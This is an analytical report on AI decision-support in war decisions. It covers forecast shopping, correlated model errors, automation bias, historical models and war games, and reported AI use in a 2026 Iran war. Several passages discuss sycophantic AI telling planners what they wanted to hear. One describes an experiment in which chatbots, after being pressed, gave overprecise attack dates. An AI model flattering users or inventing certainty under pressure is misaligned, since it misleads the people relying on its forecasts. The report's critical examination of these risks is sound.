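An analyst could use 100 runs to estimate the model's average forecast almost exactly. A dishonest analyst could instead report only a run that gave a 75% chance of victory and leave out the other 99, without saying anything false in his briefing.

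In the earlier example of two evenly matched states, a war would cause combined losses equal to 20% of the value of what they were fighting over. A leader who believes the highest estimate from 100 runs overrates his chances by 25 points, which is enough to rule out a settlement even if his rival judges the odds correctly. A leader who believes the highest of five runs overrates his chances by only about 12 points, so a settlement remains possible unless the rival overrates his own chances by more than about 8 points.

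The aide need not intend to deceive anybody. He may sincerely believe he is checking the model's work if he assumes that any forecast below 50% is a glitch and reruns the model until he gets 50% or more. He would need only two runs on average, but the forecasts he accepted would average 58%.

Choosing the assumptions is harder to detect. If the software needs settings for enemy morale, help from allies and the state of the roads, and each has three defensible values, there are 27 possible combinations. An official who wants a war can pick the one that gives the most favourable forecast. Anyone who runs the model again with those settings will get a similar answer, which makes the forecast look reliable. Making the model's answers less random would make repeated questioning less useful, but it would not stop officials from choosing favourable settings.

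This shows that officials could shop for assessments, but not how often they would. They can also shop among human experts, as they did before the Iraq war. AI mainly makes shopping quicker and cheaper, and fewer people know about it.

### What agreement among 18 agencies is worth

A leader might guard against a wrong forecast by asking several agencies and trusting it only if they agree. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller think many will probably use their own AI systems. They quote a Washington insider on the agencies' rivalry: "The Air Force won't work with the Navy." This rivalry might make it seem unlikely that the agencies would all make the same mistake.

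But if they all buy similar models, trained on similar texts, their errors will tend to point the same way. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 18 agencies and a correlation of 0.8, this is 18 / 14.6, or about 1.2. The table shows how much the correlation matters if each agency's forecast is typically off by 10 points.

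| Correlation between agencies' errors | Equivalent number of independent opinions | Typical error of the agencies' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 2.4 points |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.9 points |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 7.3 points |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 9.0 points |

Adding more agencies would hardly help, since if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand agencies would be worth less than 1.25 independent opinions. If the agencies' forecasts average 65%, a leader who treats them as independent may think the true figure is almost certainly between 60% and 70%. With errors this closely correlated, the true figure is more likely to be outside that range than inside it, and there is nearly a 30% chance that it is below 60%.

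The figure of 0.8 is invented, and nobody can calculate the real one for forecasts of war without many more scored forecasts. There is evidence that models share mistakes on other tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one large set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The *Organizing Intelligence Research Primer*, a survey of research on AI in organisations, lists the risk of a monoculture among three main challenges for leaders who use AI tools in strategic decisions.

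Agencies also share mistakes without AI. In 2002, the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector, known as Curveball, who was lying. Several agencies accepted the claim, but their agreement added little evidence to his account. Investigators could trace the claim back to him, whereas a shared error from an AI model may come from millions of documents, and no agency could identify a single source.

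A single combined forecast would also hide disagreement. Suppose 17 agencies put the chance of victory at 70% and one, which has studied the enemy's army for years, puts it at 20%. The average is 67%, so the dissenting agency lowers the figure by only three points. In 2002 the classified estimate at least included the State Department's dissent in the department's own words.

### Arguing against a number

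An official who disagrees with a general can question his motives, because everyone knows that the general commands the force he wants to use. An AI forecast seems to come from nobody in particular, although a general's staff may have chosen its assumptions.

Numbers had this effect before AI. In 1967 the American command in Vietnam would not accept an estimate of enemy strength much above 300,000, because it had been telling the public that the enemy was weakening. CIA analysts thought the true number was far higher, but the CIA eventually agreed to an estimate that left out part-time militias. The dispute was about whom to count, but a reader who saw only the total would not have known that.

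An AI forecast may hide many more such choices. A dissenter who says that the enemy's soldiers will fight hard may have to say by how many percentage points that should change the forecast. If he can't, the others at the meeting may leave it unchanged, giving his objection no weight. Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, warns that decision-support systems can introduce "unwarranted certainty and singularity" into judgements about whether a war is permissible. In the same collection of policy briefs, the political scientist Sarah Logan points out that intelligence agencies can't easily check the training data behind models they buy for credibility or outside interference.

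People are also hard to audit. A general may not know why he expects to win, and the reasons he gives may not be the real ones. But colleagues can ask him what would change his mind and remember his answer at the next meeting. If they ask a language model the same question, its explanation may not describe how it produced its forecast, and it may give a different explanation on another run.

AI could also help dissenters. A junior official who thinks an invasion will fail has little chance of persuading a group of generals, but he could cite a forecast from the ministry's own system that gives the invasion a 40% chance of success. According to a study quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *New Global Disclosure Release Analyzes Intelligence Failures*, bad news tends not to travel up a hierarchy, especially when it reflects on earlier evaluations by people higher up. A president with direct access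 to the system could see the forecast before his staff softened it.

### When deference becomes a rule

An organisation as a whole can also show automation bias, which Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis call institutional automation bias. In its weaker form, individual deference adds up as a model's output passes from analyst to supervisor to minister, so the minister receives a conclusion that appears to have been checked several times.

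In the stronger form, deference becomes part of the procedure. Suppose a ministry gives analysts two days to check each forecast, and they find few errors in the first year. The ministry cuts the time to two hours, and later drops the check. An analyst who distrusts the model then has no opportunity to question it. Hiring more sceptical analysts or training them to resist automation bias wouldn't fix this, because the ministry needs to restore the time and authority to check.

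Erskine and Davis worry most about what happens after a mistake. In Erskine's collection, they argue that relying on these systems would weaken a state's ability to examine its own decisions and reform itself. They say old chains of command would break, important steps would become hard to reconstruct, and models trained on the past would reinforce old ways of acting. Their argument is theoretical, and some of the disruption could be temporary. States also learn slowly without AI. Britain began its main inquiry into the Iraq war in 2009, six years after the invasion, and the inquiry reported in 2016.

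That inquiry could at least draw on memoranda and records of meetings. According to Erskine and Miller's summary, Logan argues in her article on accountability that bureaucracies leave documents that let others hold leaders to account, and that AI may replace part of that record with outputs nobody can explain. For a solution, she looks to international criminal courts, which have to assign responsibility even when their knowledge is incomplete. She doesn't think the solution is to make the models transparent.

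Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia weren't geneticists, but they could compare DNA evidence from mass graves with survivors' testimony and hear defence experts attack the methods. In one case, the judges decided that the attack had only strengthened their confidence in the evidence. Checking evidence this way suits an inquiry after a war better than a decision before one, because a forecast concerns events that haven't happened yet. Comparing one model's output with another's would also provide little corroboration if both models shared the same errors.

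### Responsibility and blame

Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, argues that AI in decisions about force creates a responsibility gap. A machine isn't a moral agent, so it can't bear responsibility for its output. Many people build, buy, install and use it, so no single person seems responsible either. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Sienknecht had earlier written in *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024) that a state should not be able to use lethal violence without anyone to blame for wrongdoing. As a remedy, Sienknecht proposes proxy responsibility, in which a person formally takes responsibility for what the machine does, with the support of an oversight body.

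The responsibility gap is easiest to see when a machine acts by itself. With a decision-support system, a president still orders the war and is responsible for it, whatever the system advised. Erskine calls the danger here misplaced responsibility, the illusion that the tool can be responsible in a leader's place. There may still be a real gap at lower levels. If a forecast is wrong because a contractor misunderstood a database and an analyst had no way to notice, it is unclear which of them should answer for it.

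Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, because they absorb blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. According to AIhub, people in this position also quietly correct the machine's mistakes, and the machine gets the credit for being reliable. An analyst who fixes 20 bad forecasts may therefore increase leaders' trust in the system and still be blamed for missing another.

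Following an algorithm's advice gives an official political cover only if other people then blame the official less. Experiments on this give mixed results, and none of the three described here asked about a decision to start a war. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults stories about doctors whose decisions had harmed a patient. When AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged doctors who followed the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When AI had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving the standard treatment did not protect doctors in a similar way.

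Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) studied public officials more directly in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers*. In two survey experiments about judges, they found no general tendency for people to blame a judge less for following an algorithm or more for departing from it. The effect of advice on blame didn't differ significantly between algorithms and other sources. People blamed a judge more if they thought he was giving up his responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm.

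Of these studies, *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (Walsh, 2015) deals most directly with war. Participants still held political and military leaders responsible when a weapon chose its own targets, although they also blamed its designers. The experiment concerned how a war is fought rather than whether to start one.

The experiments on judges and weapons suggest that an algorithm would give a president less political cover than he might hope. But he may count on that cover before he learns how voters will react. He also has to satisfy legislators, investigators and members of his own party, who may judge him differently from people reading a short scenario in a survey. If he goes to war despite a forecast of defeat and loses, his critics will have written proof that he ignored a warning, so he may prefer not to ask for a forecast at all.

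### How records and rivals could expose manipulation

AI could also make politicised intelligence easier to expose. In 2004 Senate investigators looking into the Iraq estimates had to ask analysts whether anyone had pressured them into changing their conclusions. Analysts might have forgotten, feared for their careers, or not recognised a hint as pressure. A decision-support system can record every question, setting and answer, along with who asked and when. An investigator could then see that an aide ran the same question 100 times, or that someone changed the assumption about enemy morale an hour before the cabinet met.

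Investigators might be able to check an official's claim even if the record is incomplete. If an official claims that a forecast of 75% came from a single run, an investigator can rerun the same model with the same inputs to see how often it reaches that figure. In the example with an average of 50%, only about one run in 160 would reach 75%. The official's result could be due to chance, but he would need to explain it. The test works only if the ministry has kept the same version of the model and the same data, and companies often replace their models.

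Records also have to be outside the control of the people they might embarrass. A president who can classify or delete the log can keep the favourable forecast and suppress the others. Officials could also avoid the log by using a system that doesn't keep one, or by settling the wording of a question over the telephone. Fear of a leak might make them less willing to ask how the war could fail.

Rival agencies could check one another's assessments before the decision, when checks would be most useful. Suppose the defence ministry presents a 70% chance of victory, and the foreign ministry has access to the same system and settings. The foreign ministry could change only the assumption about enemy morale and find that the chance falls to 45%. Ministers could then judge whether enemy soldiers are likely to flee, even if they can't judge a neural network. This would be better than an argument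 between two experts who don't explain their opinions.

The check would work best if the agencies also had different models and sources, so that they didn't all miss the same thing. It would still depend on leaders paying attention. The State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme was in the classified estimate before Congress voted in October 2002, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary.

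## Computer models and war games in earlier war decisions

Governments consulted computer models and war games long before language models existed. Declassified records from the Soviet Union's last years, the Vietnam War and the months before the invasion of Iraq show what officials put into the models and games, what came out and what leaders did with the results.

### The Soviet model that scored the risk of attack

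In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, began using a computer model to warn of an American surprise attack. The model was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", as was a worldwide effort to collect signs that the West was preparing one. The most detailed American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence work for the White House.

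KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so they set out to measure the two countries' relative power. Their database held about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength. These were reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The software combined these data into one score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100.

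| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score by 1984 |
| 40 | The danger threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, received monthly reports based on the model. Some KGB officers had expected technological progress to raise the score, but it fell.

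A ratio was a poor measure of this danger. If Soviet power grew by 10% while American power grew by 30%, a score of 60 would drop to 51, even though the Soviet Union had become stronger. Nuclear deterrence depends on the victim's ability to hit back. The board estimated that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their military objectives. That would still have been about 1,500 warheads, enough to destroy every large American city.

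The data also couldn't show whether the model was right to assume that a low score meant an attack was likely. The United States had been the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had not attacked. Better figures on Soviet currency reserves would only have made the score more accurate.

### How the evidence came to match the fear

From early 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks on preparations for an attack, even if they had found nothing new. Moscow asked them to watch banks, slaughterhouses, and the movement of gold and jewellery. According to the board, the officers in London who worked on these reports did not believe an attack was near, but they sent what Moscow wanted. One report described a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow praised it. Another, sent as a top-priority cable, repeated a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise.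 KGB reports usually left out specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell a spy's information from a newspaper's.

The leaders' fear led to more reports, which made them more afraid. Moscow praised reports that fitted what it already believed, much as raters reward a language model during training for answers that fit their own beliefs. The Czechoslovak and East German services were working from the same list, so their reports were weaker confirmation than they seemed.

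It is much less clear how far the computer itself influenced the Politburo. The board relayed a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if the score fell below 40, but found no sign that the model was tied to military plans or that the Politburo had prepared any plans based on it. The board suspected that a scientific-seeming model would have appealed to the top leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, describes an article from the period that called the results of a computerised Soviet method for comparing the two sides "highly objective".

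Historians still disagree sharply about how real the war scare was, as the National Security Archive (2015) noted when it published the board's report. Soviet documents that the National Security Archive (2018) released indicate that senior officials feared a Western first strike to varying degrees.

The fear would probably have existed without the model. Soviet planners calculated that new American missiles in Europe could leave Moscow with about eight minutes' warning, and their military doctrine favoured striking first. The navy was already working to launch submarine missiles faster in 1980, when the score was presumably higher. The score also does not seem to have driven policy, because the fear faded from autumn 1984 even though the score that year was 45, close to the danger threshold. By then the expected attack had not come, and several of the leaders most suspicious of the United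 States had died or lost their posts. The model may have made an existing suspicion look more certain, but there is little evidence that it created the suspicion.

### What the Soviet case means for overconfidence

RYaN's output encouraged fear rather than hopes of an easy victory. In the bargaining model, a state that underrates its strength demands less, which makes a settlement easier to reach. But fear can cause war if a leader thinks that the enemy is about to attack and that striking first would reduce the damage.

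In an invented example, a leader counts being struck first as a loss of 100, striking first as a loss of 80, and peace as no loss. If he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is q, waiting has an expected loss of 100q, so striking first looks better to him only if q is above 80%. If his evidence supports a 50% chance of attack, he should wait, but if overconfidence makes him 90% sure, he may start a nuclear war.

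The danger in the Soviet case was therefore overprecision rather than overestimation. How a system misleads leaders depends on its builders' assumptions and the information its users send it.

People made the same kind of mistake without a computer. In 1984 American intelligence agencies wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board concluded that the evidence had never supported such certainty. In November 1983, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The American officers in charge of the exercise did nothing. The board thought this was the right decision, but that the officers had made it by instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might fear an attack.

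### Grading the hamlets of South Vietnam

The American military launched the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to measure whether the South Vietnamese government was gaining control of the countryside. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes the system as a combination of a population database and monthly surveys that was highly controversial at the time. American advisers in each district graded every hamlet from A, for secure, down to E, and a computer combined the grades into national totals. In *Bill Warnock's War Story # 6*, Warnock (2019) recalls having to complete a district's quarterly report while briefly posted there in 1972, during a North Vietnamese offensive.

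The original version averaged 18 grades, nine for security and nine for development. Suppose a hamlet had good schools, clinics and roads but guerrillas nearby, so its adviser gave it all As for development and all Ds for security. If an A counts as 5 and a D as 2, the average is 3.5, between a B and a C. The national totals for relatively secure hamlets included every hamlet with a C or better, so they would have included this one.

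Officials used those totals to argue that the war was going well. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) discusses them alongside the count of enemy troops, which the military and the CIA were also disputing in 1967. Late that year officials said that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in relatively secure areas. That figure fell to about 60% after communist forces attacked more than a hundred cities and towns in the Tet Offensive of January 1968, of which the system had given no warning.

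The scores did contain real information. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later statistical analysis, found that killings of civilians varied with how much territory each side controlled, as the theory of civil war predicts. Random or wholly invented scores would not have produced that pattern. But scores that are good enough for comparing thousands of hamlets can still mislead a president when they are combined into a national figure.

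President Johnson committed combat troops in 1965, two years before the system existed, so it can't have influenced that decision. It may have helped officials defend the war in 1967, but they also had enemy body counts and other favourable numbers, and they would probably have continued without it. According to the historian Richard Hunt, by Richard Nixon's presidency the White House found the system's results vague and ambiguous and knew that people doubted claims based on them.

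### The war games that leaders ignored

Before the American escalation, officials had received a much more accurate warning from SIGMA, a series of war games that the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967. People, not computers, decided the results. According to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964), three teams of about 15 officials played two moves in April 1964 under "free adjudication", in which umpires used their own judgement to decide what each move achieved.

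Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the American side repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, even when the games' scenario, rules and players changed. The director of a 1964 game thought North Vietnam could probably keep up its pressure while absorbing any punishment the South could then deliver. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, also describes a 1964 game, in which General Earle Wheeler, then head of the US Army, led the team playing North Vietnam. His team responded to the bombing by sending more troops south.

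Two players wrote that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing: George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, and John McCone, the director of the CIA. Ball cited a game when he asked the secretary of state why the government was still considering air strikes. But Air Force General Curtis LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McGeorge Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also dismissed them.

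LeMay had an interest in defending bombing, but his objection had some merit. If the umpires already doubted that bombing would work, its failure in their games was not independent evidence against it. Repeating the games with new players would not remove that bias. People also remember the SIGMA games because they turned out to be right, and may have forgotten others that were wrong.

It is uncertain whether President Johnson saw the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they got past McNamara. But according to Kempster, Robert Johnson, the State Department official who ran the study that included Wheeler's game, believed the president had probably read the study's findings.

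Even a president who read and believed these forecasts might have gone ahead with the bombing. Robert Johnson's committee could not suggest another strategy that would prevent a communist victory, and policymakers would not accept a negotiated settlement they expected to lead to one. Ford, in a CIA history of the decision, writes that leaders ignored unwelcome estimates and war games because they saw bombing as the only hope of preventing a collapse of morale in South Vietnam. They were gambling to avoid a loss, which is one of the biases on Kahneman and Renshon's list, and a more accurate forecast of the bombing would not have made that loss more acceptable to them.

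### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002 the American military held an exercise called Millennium Challenge, set in 2007, to test a new way of winning wars quickly. It combined computer simulations with real troops, and U.S. Joint Forces Command counted more than 13,500 participants at 25 locations. The American side, Blue, had a form of decision support called operational net assessment, a database on the enemy's military, politics and economy that was supposed to help commanders predict the effects of their actions.

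Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, Red. Blue sent him an ultimatum with a deadline, moved warships into the Gulf and rejected his offers to talk, so he decided to strike first. His simulated missiles overwhelmed the fleet. The controllers then ruled that only four Blue ships had sunk, none of them a major warship.

Van Riper objected in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that the controllers had based the losses on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue. A fault in the simulation favoured Red by preventing Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when a retired naval officer removed every hit by those missiles, he found that only one more ship would have survived.

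From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to Red's forces directly. Controllers told Red to switch on its air defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. They forbade Red to use chemical weapons. When Blue could not gather enough troops to capture four islands, controllers had Red's soldiers surrender on two of them. Blue also fired 67 more defensive missiles than it would have had in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

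Blue's database was no more useful. Blue had an intelligence summary showing that Red was practising simultaneous missile strikes on an important American ship, but did not foresee the attack. The database also included details of how Red avoided radio by using couriers and signal lights, yet Blue kept trying to disrupt Red's electronic communications. Blue's commander later cited a planned raid as proof of the database's value. According to Van Riper, the information for the raid had come directly from the controllers, and staff linked it to the database afterwards.

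Van Riper was not a neutral witness, and he called his assessments subjective. The controllers had good reason to continue the $250 million exercise after its first battle, because thousands of troops were waiting to take part in scheduled landings and parachute drops. But they could have restored the ships for training and still recorded the defeat as a finding of the exercise. The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) compared the dispute to Japan's rehearsal for the 1942 Battle of Midway, where Japan lost four carriers. During the rehearsal, umpires had cancelled the sinking of several Japanese carriers.

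Nate Jones, the researcher who obtained Van Riper's report, thinks it foreshadowed the difficulties of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the National Security Archive (2024). An honest result from the exercise might have reduced confidence in the new way of fighting, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the invasion. Iraq lacked the simulated enemy's ability to attack a fleet, and the exercise did not test what would happen after the enemy's government fell.

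### What carries over to AI

A Politburo member could not ask RYaN why American superiority should lead to an attack. A language model can answer that question, and might mention that the United States did not attack when it alone had nuclear weapons. This advantage helps only if someone asks. RYaN's score, however, didn't change with the opinions of the person reading it, which is a safeguard that a chatbot lacks.

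AI could also keep information that the older systems discarded. The Hamlet Evaluation System reduced an adviser's knowledge to letter grades because computers then could do little with written reports. A language model could read thousands of full reports and preserve a warning that a hamlet with a new school was unsafe at night. It could not supply what a newly arrived adviser did not know, or what collectors missed because they looked only for signs of attack. With such a model, the KGB could have gathered reports of every blood drive in Britain without relying on officers who doubted the exercise.

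AI players could run hundreds of war games in a night, whereas each SIGMA game took almost 1,000 hours of work. With that many games, analysts could have answered LeMay by varying the assumed effect of bombing to see how strong it would have to be for North Vietnam to give in. If the bombing failed even under assumptions that LeMay accepted, he would have found the result harder to dismiss. The games could also have compared bombing with withdrawal or a negotiated settlement, but they could not have made a president accept an option he had already ruled out.

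## AI and judgement in the 2026 Iran war

Historians waited decades for the records of the Soviet war scare and the Vietnam war games. The United States and Israel began their war against Iran only on 28 February 2026, and most of what the public knows about it comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Their accounts are fairly detailed about how American forces used AI to fight and how President Donald Trump decided to attack, but contain very little that connects the two.

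### What American forces used AI for

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the command declined to comment. The day before the attack, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, though the Pentagon had six months to phase them out. The order came after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its products for every lawful purpose.

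Officers probably reached Claude through the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine satellite images, sensor data and other intelligence. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) infers this from Palantir's work for the Pentagon and an earlier operation in Venezuela, and notes that the details of Claude's use against Iran are not public. Defense One (2026) lists Maven's core functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. One was a primary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. *Human oversight won't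 solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says that outdated data probably caused the targeting error.

Most of this concerns how to fight a war, not whether to start one. The simulated battle scenarios could be an exception, but the phrase could mean anything from testing whether a bomber would get past an air defence battery to predicting how the government in Tehran would react to the death of its leader. Only the second kind of simulation would have helped Trump much in deciding whether to attack, and no simulation results have become public.

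### Who promised the president a quick war

The optimistic forecasts known to have reached Trump came from people. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) describes a secret presentation that the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, gave him in the White House Situation Room on 11 February, to which Trump replied, "Sounds good to me." Netanyahu's team had told Trump that bombing could destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme in a few weeks. They expected Iran to be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil and gas shipping route, and unlikely to hit American interests in neighbouring countries. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, expected street protests to resume and thought bombing could help the opposition overthrow the government.

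American analysts assessed these claims overnight and divided the plan into four aims: killing the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei; crippling Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours; a popular uprising; and a new secular government. They judged the first two achievable and the last two unrealistic. The next day the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told Trump that the scenarios for regime change were "farcical", although he added that wars are unpredictable and regime change could happen. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the Israelis routinely oversold their plans.

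The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole American intelligence community, reached a similar conclusion about a week before the war. According to Navy Times (2026), it judged that neither limited air strikes nor a long campaign was likely to put a new government in power, even if Khamenei died. The council had reason to fear giving unwelcome advice, because the director of national intelligence had fired its acting head in 2025 after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration on immigration. The White House would not say whether Trump had received the new assessment, The Times of Israel reported, but Ratcliffe had told him much the same in person.

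Caine also warned Trump that a major campaign would use up a large share of America's missile interceptors and that Iran might block the strait. Trump assumed that the Iranian government would give in before that happened. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew the war would be all right, Trump answered, "Because it always is." The Irish Times traces his confidence partly to Iran's weak response when American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and partly to the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 without any American deaths.

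This looks like overestimation, mainly of the United States' ability to win quickly and with few losses. In the bargaining model, a leader who expects few losses from a war demands more from a settlement. He may also have less patience for talks. In the last week of February, Trump's envoys told him that they could probably negotiate something with Iran but that it would take months.

Caine believed his job was to present options and risks, not to tell the president what to do. He might describe the difficulty of one part of the operation and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs. Caine meant these as separate points, but Trump seemed to think that the second cancelled the first. A leader who has mostly made up his mind could easily misread a language model in the same way if it gives a balanced list of risks and advantages with no recommendation.

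### Whether intelligence failed

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that American intelligence agencies did their job but the president failed to use their work. It attributes this to "permission capture", in which a leader gives more weight to people who make action sound possible than to those who raise complications. The article draws on Betts's argument that intelligence failures often occur in leaders' use of intelligence rather than in analysts' work. It rejects the more forgiving view that Trump made a defensible choice between experts who disagreed, because most of his senior advisers dismissed regime change outright.

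That answer is convincing about regime change but less so about the decision to attack. Trump said that regime change would be "their problem", and he remained interested in the two aims his analysts had called achievable. He could reasonably have thought that American intelligence supported a more limited war. At the final meeting on 26 February, Vice President JD Vance called the war a bad idea but promised to support it, according to Cockatoo's *How Trump’s Advisers Felt About Going to War With Iran*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio opposed a war for regime change, but treated weakening Iran's forces as a separate question.

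The analysts may also have been too optimistic about one of those two aims, crippling Iran's power to threaten its neighbours. Just Security reports that leaked wartime assessments found Iran's conventional forces damaged but not eliminated, and that Iran could still do harm through missiles, drones, allied militias and the strait. That aim may have been achievable, but not quickly. The clearest warnings Trump disregarded were about the strait and the interceptors.

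A better forecast of regime change, from a person or a machine, would probably not have stopped this war. Trump already had a good forecast and said his decision did not depend on it. The episode is evidence for the earlier point that leaders trust welcome advice more than unwelcome advice, but not for deference to a machine, since nobody has shown that a machine advised him.

### Confidence from operations that AI helped with

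AI may have made Trump more confident without forecasting anything. The Wall Street Journal reports that the military also used Claude in the operation against Maduro, which strengthened Trump's belief in American forces. If AI helps an operation succeed, and that success convinces a president that the next one will be easy, AI has contributed to overconfidence even if all its answers were accurate.

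The weakest part of this argument is Claude's contribution to the raid, which is unknown. Special forces captured or killed well-guarded men long before language models existed, and no one has reported that Trump credited AI with the success. But the possibility deserves attention because tests of an AI system's forecasts would never detect it. The president would be making the mistake, by treating the capture of one man as a guide to a war against a country of about 90 million people.

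AI may also have made attacking Iran look easier. A lecturer on war at Newcastle University, whom Fortune (2026) names only as Jones, said that strikes of that speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. He may be right about the speed. But the United States opened its wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 with very large air campaigns, without language models, so it could surely have attacked Iran in some other way.

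Fast targeting can also make a war look more successful than it is. Pentagon briefings during the war emphasised daily measures of success, according to Just Security, while intelligence assessments were less favourable. A system that helps forces hit 1,000 targets in a day will make such measures look impressive. As with the hamlet grades in Vietnam, the figures can be accurate and still be a poor guide to whether the enemy is close to giving in.

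### The claim that AI predicted a quick collapse

During the war, a much stronger claim spread that sycophantic AI had given American planners the answers they wanted. In *Costly reliance* (2026), a column published in Dawn on 4 April, the lawyer Rafia Zakaria wrote that AI models run before the war had made extremely optimistic predictions. She cited only unnamed "news reports".

The claim had appeared about two weeks earlier in *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?*, by Mohammed Omar, on a website called House of Saud. The article opens by asserting that "AI simulations projected rapid regime collapse" and that AI logistics models forecast that securing the Strait of Hormuz would take 12 hours. Nobody has published these simulations, named the system that ran them or identified an official who saw the results. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command simulated battles,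 but simulating battles is very different from forecasting that Iran's government would fall.

The evidence for the claim is therefore missing. The forecasts that Zakaria attributes to AI are also very close to ones that reporters have traced to people:

| Forecast attributed to AI | Who is known to have made a similar forecast | Who doubted it before the war |
|---|---|---|
| The government would fall quickly | Netanyahu and his team | Ratcliffe, Rubio, Vance and the National Intelligence Council |
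| Iranians would take to the streets | Mossad | The analysts who assessed Netanyahu's plan |
| Iran would not close the Strait of Hormuz | Netanyahu's team and Trump | Caine and Vance |
| The war would be short | Trump | Vance, who expected it to be unpredictable |

This overlap doesn't rule out a role for AI. Planners could have entered the Israeli assumptions into a model and got the Israeli conclusions back, which would have looked like independent support. Someone in the Pentagon may well have asked a chatbot a leading question and liked the answer. But an optimistic AI forecast would not by itself show that sycophancy was to blame. An investigator would also have to find that the model gave a gloomier answer to people who expected the war to go badly, and that its answer changed what somebody in authority believed. Srivatsan's argument that AI reinforced existing military doctrine before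 this war lacks the same kind of evidence.

*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, makes a more cautious version of the claim. Marcus started from a diplomat's remark that the United States had presumably used AI in its strategy, and thought it easy to imagine that some senior officials had succumbed to sycophancy. This was a guess, in a post he presented as a "hot take". A reader replied that just before the war the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had put the odds of replacing Iran's government with an acceptable one at basically zero. Nobody can verify either claim, but the reply is a reminder that chatbots would not necessarily all have given optimistic answers about the war.

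A persistent user can get far more precision from a chatbot than the facts allow, as a Jerusalem Post experiment showed in February. The newspaper asked four AI systems for the exact day on which the United States would attack Iran, then pressed them to narrow their answers. One refused at first but then answered, and two gave dates quickly. Later versions added longer caveats but still named dates. No one outside a few governments could have known the date, and Trump had not settled it. The experiment does not show whether the systems expected an easy victory.

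### A memo from Claude, written afterwards

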